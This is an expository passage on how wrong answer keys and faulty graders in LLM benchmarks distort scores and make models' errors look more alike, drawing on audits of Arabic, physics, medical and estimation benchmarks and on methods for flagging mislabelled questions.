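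*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, notes that wrong keys limit the best achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. The model's developers also audited several benchmarks themselves, using three frontier models to review every question that at least one strong model had missed. On a version of MMLU in Arabic dialects, they removed 935 of 15,675 questions, or 6.0%. The reviewing models attributed the fault to the answer key in 48% of these, which is about 2.9% of the benchmark. The method can't find faults in questions where all the strong models were marked correct, including any where they all matched a wrong key.

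Newer and harder benchmarks can be much worse. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. Three of these drew on public exercises and exams or were comparable to them in difficulty. On those three, the physicists looked at 152 cases in which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed four to the model and 148 to the benchmark or the grader. One program for comparing formulas gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

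The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score before and after the physicists corrected the grading and either repaired or removed faulty questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
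| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores before and after don't cover exactly the same questions, so the differences reflect more than corrections. On CritPt, most of the rise came from grading. Before the physicists changed any wording, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they reviewed. But on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, anyone studying this model's original "errors" would have been studying mostly right answers.

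The choice of questions to review can also favour one model. For the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time. A faulty question that it answered as the key required even once would have stayed in the test and could still count against other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol on PHYBench and UGPhysics before the correction and trailed it afterwards, and the selection may explain some of that change.

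*HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average across the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

The rate of label errors an audit finds also depends on how strict the auditor is. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 450 suspicious items from a test of which of two replies people prefer, and it judged 191 labels to be wrong. At least two of three models agreed that 118 were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. Preferences are more debatable than facts, but a fivefold range is still a reason not to treat any single rate as exact.

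### Removing faulty keys without removing shared mistakes

Many audits flag questions on which capable models agree but their answer differs from the answer key. This finds faulty keys efficiently, but it also flags questions on which capable models share a misconception. Deleting every flagged question would therefore remove these shared errors, which are the easiest to predict.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add to the item response model a ceiling, the chance that even an extremely able model matches the answer key. For each question, they fit one curve with a ceiling of 1 and another with a ceiling of 0. If the second fits better, stronger models tend to match the key less often, and the question is suspicious. They applied this method to seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models.

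The method flagged 874 questions. Using assessments from several strong models, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the questions that weren't flagged. The other 19% of flagged questions, about 166, may reflect real errors that strong models share. This division is uncertain because GPT-5.4 is a strong model and may make the same errors.

A simpler filter relies only on agreement between models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3,076 medical questions. They flagged the questions that all twelve models got wrong and at least eight answered the same way, then inspected these for recurring patterns. A forecaster who always predicted the most popular answer would correctly predict at least two thirds of the models' replies to the flagged questions. But some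 of these questions may be ones where the models were right and the answer key was wrong, and agreement alone can't distinguish those from shared mistakes.

A safer audit would have experts answer the questions without seeing the answer key or the models' answers. This is practical for a strong model, which makes only about 50 apparent errors in 1,000 questions. The experts should also check a sample of its apparent successes, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key counts as correct.

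### Which results have been checked

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested directly whether faulty answer keys explained shared errors. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 problems that ask for quantities people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

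All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this common trend, the errors of two models on the same problems still had an average correlation between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method. To find possible faults in the answer key, they looked for problems where the models broadly agreed but differed from the key by a factor of at least about 30. They found 29 such problems, or 5.5%. They could check the true value for four of these, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed.

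Removing all 29 flagged problems reduced the typical shared error by 5.3%, from 1.414 to 1.339 orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that faulty keys are not the main source of the shared errors. This is good evidence for the models they tested, but those models had at most 72 billion parameters and did badly on the task. The best model came within a factor of about three of the key on only 34% of the problems, so the flagged problems made up at most 8% of any model's misses. A model that was right on 95% of the problems would miss only about 26, and all of those could be flagged problems.

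The evidence on more capable models has passed fewer of these tests. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy within every subject of MMLU-Pro, so a different mix of subjects can't explain the trend. But questions within a subject differ in difficulty, and the answer keys may contain errors.

Faulty answer keys could also account for part of the rise that Kim and colleagues found on MMLU, where weak pairs gave the same answer on 52% of the questions both got wrong and strong pairs did so on 74%. Suppose a strong pair shares 1,000 errors, 260 of which are correct answers that the key marks wrong, and a weak pair shares 4,000, including 100 of that kind. Without those questions, agreement would be 65% for the strong pair and 51% for the weak one. The gap would shrink from 22 points to 14, and differences in difficulty might explain some of the rest.

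Questions of doubtful quality can change how predictable a model's errors look even when they barely affect its accuracy. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, found that models that get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong option. Leaving out the doubtful questions changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but for a model that scores 95%, 1.3 points is about a quarter of its errors.

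None of the studies described so far reports how well the errors of weak and strong models can be predicted on equally difficult questions with independently checked answer keys.
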